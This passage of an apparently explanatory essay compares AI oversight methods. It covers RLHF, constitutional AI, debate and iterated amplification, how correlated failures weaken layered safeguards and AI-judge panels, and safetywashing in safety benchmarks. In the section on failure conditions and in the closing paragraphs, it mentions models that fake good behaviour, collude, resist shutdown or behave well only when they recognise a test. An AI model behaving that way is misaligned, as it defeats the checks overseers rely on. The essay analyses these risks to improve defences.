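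The method requires tasks that can be split into parts that make sense separately. Each new model must also imitate the team closely, since errors can build up. If every round preserved 98% of the team's reliability, about 82% would remain after ten rounds.

In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested a closely related idea on whole books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the book. Human raters could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books.

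Models can now read an entire book at once, so developers no longer need to split it up to get a summary. This may have removed the commercial reason to develop the splitting method, but there is still a safety reason, because splitting would make the summary easier for a person to check.

### Why AI feedback spread and debate did not

Delaney and colleagues put debate and iterated amplification in the same research area as RLHF and constitutional AI. All four supply a training signal. By 2024, RLHF and constitutional AI could already make chatbots more helpful or less offensive. Debate and amplification were too early in development to improve a product and might still need years of research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that would improve products sooner.

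Debate and amplification, like certified training, supplied a training signal, but that wasn't enough to get them adopted. Their poor fit with today's pipeline may have contributed. But constitutional AI was also new, and developers changed their training to accommodate it because it solved a problem they already had.

Developers may also be using parts of these methods without saying so. A company could have one model criticise another's answers during training and never call it debate. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

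The need for debate has also changed since 2018. When people find it hard to judge a mathematical proof or a piece of code, developers can often use a proof checker or tests to produce the reward. These require fewer resources than a debate and don't depend on a judge's opinion. Debate would be most valuable for questions that no program can check, such as whether a research plan is safe, but it is also hardest to show that debate works on those questions.

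## What is at risk when safety methods are chosen for convenience

Leading developers use RLHF and AI feedback, while debate and iterated amplification have mostly stayed in research papers. How much this matters depends on whether the methods in use miss the same problems. If they do, using several adds little, because none can catch what the others let through.

Developers rely heavily on combining methods, a strategy known as defence in depth. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), all current ways of managing AI risk have flaws, but layering them "can offer much stronger protection". Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that people widely recommend layering although nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails independently. Their own study could not show that its safeguards failed independently.

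### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven techniques. Four of them are RLHF, AI feedback (the method behind constitutional AI), debate and iterated amplification. In the fifth, weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope it will outperform the supervisor. In the sixth, representation engineering, they find patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. The seventh, Scientist AI, is a proposal for systems that explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

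They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique. One is that developers won't pay its safety tax. The other six concern the AI systems themselves:

- Their abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Several systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
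- Judging a model's work is about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in safety training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Would its safety tax prevent its use? | Other conditions that might defeat it (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | 6 |
| Representation engineering | No | 2 |
| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
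| Iterated amplification | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the six conditions. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the pipeline. All three techniques start from a pretrained model, so they inherit any problems that pretraining creates. They also need someone or something to judge the model's answers reliably.

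Techniques with a high safety tax avoid some of these problems because they depart from the usual way of training models, which is also why the tax is high. Iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities through supervised steps instead of ordinary pretraining, which seems to be where models pick up the "evil" characters behind some broad misbehaviour. Scientist AI would have no goals to hide, and so no reason to fake good behaviour. But to use either technique, developers would have to give up the training method that produces the most capable models.

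Representation engineering is an exception, so a convenient method does not have to fail in the same way as the others. It takes few resources and works on existing models, yet only two conditions count against it, and it shares only one of them with debate.

Dung and Mai call this conceptual analysis exploratory. They ran no experiments and counted a condition if it created any non-negligible chance of failure, so the numbers don't show how often a technique would fail. Their text also doesn't match their table in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its count from one to three. The untried techniques may look better than RLHF partly because fewer people have had a chance to see them fail.

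### Five safeguards with one weakness

Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. A request causes harm only if all five miss it. If the safeguards fail independently, this happens for one in 100,000 harmful requests (0.1⁵).

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a language that none of them handles well. This cause is present in 5% of harmful requests and defeats all five safeguards. In the other 95%, each safeguard still fails about 5.3% of the time for its own reasons, which brings its total back to 10%. The chance that all five fail is

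0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ = 5.00004%.

Each safeguard is exactly as good as before, but together they let through about 5,000 times as many harmful requests.

| Safeguards | Harmful requests that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Five that fail independently | 1 |
| Five with a shared cause of failure | 5,000 |
| The same five, plus a sixth with the same weakness | 5,000 |
| The same five, plus an independent one that fails 30% of the time | 1,500 |

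The candidate that misses 30% is the better choice for sixth place, because it catches 70% of the requests that get past all the other safeguards. But if the developer tests the two candidates separately, the one that misses 10% will easily score higher. Even an independent safeguard that missed 90% would reduce the total to 4,500, a larger reduction than any number of safeguards with the shared weakness could achieve.

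Engineers have long dealt with the same problem. Two backup pumps in one basement are little better than one if a flood can disable both. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such common-cause failures as important contributors to risk in commercial nuclear power plants, whose risk assessments model them explicitly.

### How much AI systems' errors overlap

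The 50% share in the example is invented, but researchers have measured large overlaps between the errors of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas there would probably have been no such pairs if their errors had been independent.

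Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of their quality would almost never be wrong together.

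Using models from different companies helps only a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. The problem may also get worse as models improve, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that more capable models make more correlated errors.

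These experiments studied judges, not complete sets of safeguards. But AI feedback, many reward models and many output filters also rely on language models to make similar judgements, so some of the same overlap seems likely.

Redundancy can help even when failures overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which separate programmers wrote software from the same specification, but used AI coding agents instead. The agents wrote 48 working versions, and each ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that safeguards based on the same written policy could also fail together where that policy is ambiguous.

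But when three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen below one. The overlap in their failures eliminated most of the possible benefit, but a two-thirds reduction is still useful.

A convenient method can also bring some independence. Cunningham and colleagues tried adding either a linear probe or a second, smaller language model to their main classifier for dangerous requests. The probe used less compute and helped more, and its scores were less correlated with the main classifier's than the smaller model's were, even though the developers had trained everything on the same kind of data. The comparison is imperfect because the probe also outperformed the smaller model when each worked alone.

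### Measuring progress where it is easy

A developer who chooses methods by their test scores may also credit a method with gains it did not cause. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a test of truthfulness. Its successor is larger, uses a new safety technique and scores 75%. If the larger model would have scored 74% anyway, the technique added only one of the fifteen points. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

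Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the scores into one capability score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means that they always score as less safe.

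| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
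| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability, and the choice of formula alone could determine whether a benchmark fell in that half. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates calibration, had a correlation of only 0.20.

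Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest. People tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the reason. The correlations depend on which models the researchers include. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) objected that newer models may be more capable and may also have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. adamk agreed that the correlations do not prove causation, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve.

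They want safety researchers to work on those problems. They would also like to find training techniques that improve safety along with capability. A technique that fits the pipeline could therefore be what they are looking for, provided researchers compare its results with what the same model would have done without it. Their argument does not favour inconvenient methods as such.

Later benchmarks have produced mixed results. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, safety correlated with general quality at only about 0.10, so a test can mostly separate the two.

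In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between safety and general knowledge scores can depend on how researchers score a single safety benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71. When they counted only how many safe records the models recognised, it was 0.16.

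R-Judge's official score has a worse problem. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. The official formula combines the two figures as

2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Wang and colleagues also compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. This is not surprising, because the benchmarks test different behaviours, but developers who relied on different benchmarks could easily choose different models.

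The larger gap is that few benchmarks look for problems nobody had anticipated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found only two that do. Of the 210, 170 test only for known types of risk, usually with fixed prompts. They describe current benchmarks as "optimized for ease of measurement". Tests of AI agents have similar limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 such benchmarks run in a sandbox and 28 score results with fixed rules.

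Benchmarks for known risks also favour methods that learn from labels, and this may have happened in the comparisons of probes and SAEs. If five safeguards share a weakness that no benchmark tests, all five could score very well while the developer has no sign of the 5% that gets past them.

### Keeping methods in reserve

An unused method can also become harder to use. The people who understand it move to other work, its software stops running on new chips, and its published results describe models that nobody uses any more. There is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens to oversight techniques. Meanwhile, the methods in use keep improving, which would make it even harder to switch to the unused one.

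Dung and Mai argue that developers should keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change. In their example, it is not yet clear whether today's training will produce models that seriously resist shutdown, but if it does, developers would benefit from having another way to train agents ready. A reserve method could also serve as a held-out check, because nobody would have trained the model against it.

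Suppose it costs $2 million a year for ten years to keep an oversight method ready for use, and there is a 10% chance that a developer will need it. The $20 million is worth spending if having the method ready when it is needed would save the developer more than $200 million. Savings that large seem plausible for a problem that could delay a leading company's next model by a year, but not for every technique in the research literature.

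AI tools make software much quicker to rebuild, as with the verifier that two people built in two months, so there is probably less reason to keep complete systems ready. Testing a method on a leading model, collecting human judgements and changing a training pipeline may still take much longer. A sensible reserve might therefore be a small team that tries the method on each new generation of models and publishes any failures.

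Companies may not want to pay for techniques with a high safety tax if their competitors don't. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects would be better placed to develop such techniques, because those projects are under less pressure to keep up with competitors.

### The case for convenient methods

A developer can reasonably reply that a method protects nobody until someone uses it, and that convenient methods get used. The worked example supports this for the first safeguard. Suppose ten developers have no protection. If all ten adopt a convenient method that misses 10% of harmful requests, 10% of those requests get through. If only one adopts an inconvenient method that misses 30%, and the rest adopt nothing, an average of 93% get through.

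The convenient method's advantage shrinks with each further safeguard. Once all ten developers have the first one, a second convenient safeguard with the same weakness would reduce failures from 10% to about 5.3%. The less convenient, independent method would reduce them to 3% for each developer who used it, so it would achieve a lower average only if about two-thirds of the developers adopted it. By the sixth safeguard, another convenient one would achieve almost nothing, and the independent method would be the better choice even if only one developer adopted it, because the average would fall from 5% to 4.65%.

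Convenience is therefore a good reason to start with RLHF and learned classifiers, and a poor reason to keep adding methods like them.

A method may also be inconvenient because it is immature. Cunningham and colleagues say that running costs and refusals limited the use of the first constitutional classifiers. Waiting for a method to improve can be sensible, but these classifiers improved because Anthropic kept working on them.

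In the example, an independent safeguard still helps catch harmful requests even when it is immature. If it misses 60% of them instead of 30%, the safeguards together miss 3%, still well below 5%. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose each of the five safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others. Together they block about 4.9%. Adding an immature sixth safeguard that wrongly blocks 5% would raise this to 9.7%, which is too high for most products. The developer could use the new safeguard only to flag requests for further review, but would then need someone to pay for the reviews.

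An immature method may also be less independent of the other safeguards than it looks. The 1.5% figure assumes that the new safeguard does as well on requests that defeat the others as it does on the rest. If it misses 90% of the requests that defeat the others, the total falls only to 4.5%. To establish independence, the developer has to run all the safeguards on the same difficult requests and count how many get past every one, because safeguards with different designs can still miss the same requests.

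The most serious objection is that spending money on weak alternatives leaves less for strong methods. Kohli provides some support for this. The best single judge was almost as accurate as the whole panel on one set of questions (71.8% against 72.0%) and clearly better on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Adding eight more judges therefore made almost no difference on the first set and lowered accuracy on the other two, partly because the judges voted and the weaker ones could outvote the best. In the example, however, any one safeguard can block a request, so a weak safeguard cannot undo a strong one's block.

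Whether the objection holds in the example depends on how the developer would spend the money. Halving the failures specific to each of the five safeguards would leave the total at 5%, because almost all the harm comes from the shared cause. Reducing the shared cause would help much more. If the cause is a language that the safeguards handle badly, more training data in that language might remove 80% of the problem and cut the total to 1%, below the 1.5% from adding the independent method. Fixing the existing safeguards is the better investment if the same money can remove more than 70% of the shared cause.

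To fix a weakness in its safeguards, a developer has to know the cause. A missing language, for example, is easy to find and fix. But if models have learned to behave well only when they recognise a test, safeguards that depend on their visible behaviour may all give reassuring results, and nobody will know what to fix. An independent method could then be worth paying for even if it is weak, because it might be the first to show that there is a problem.
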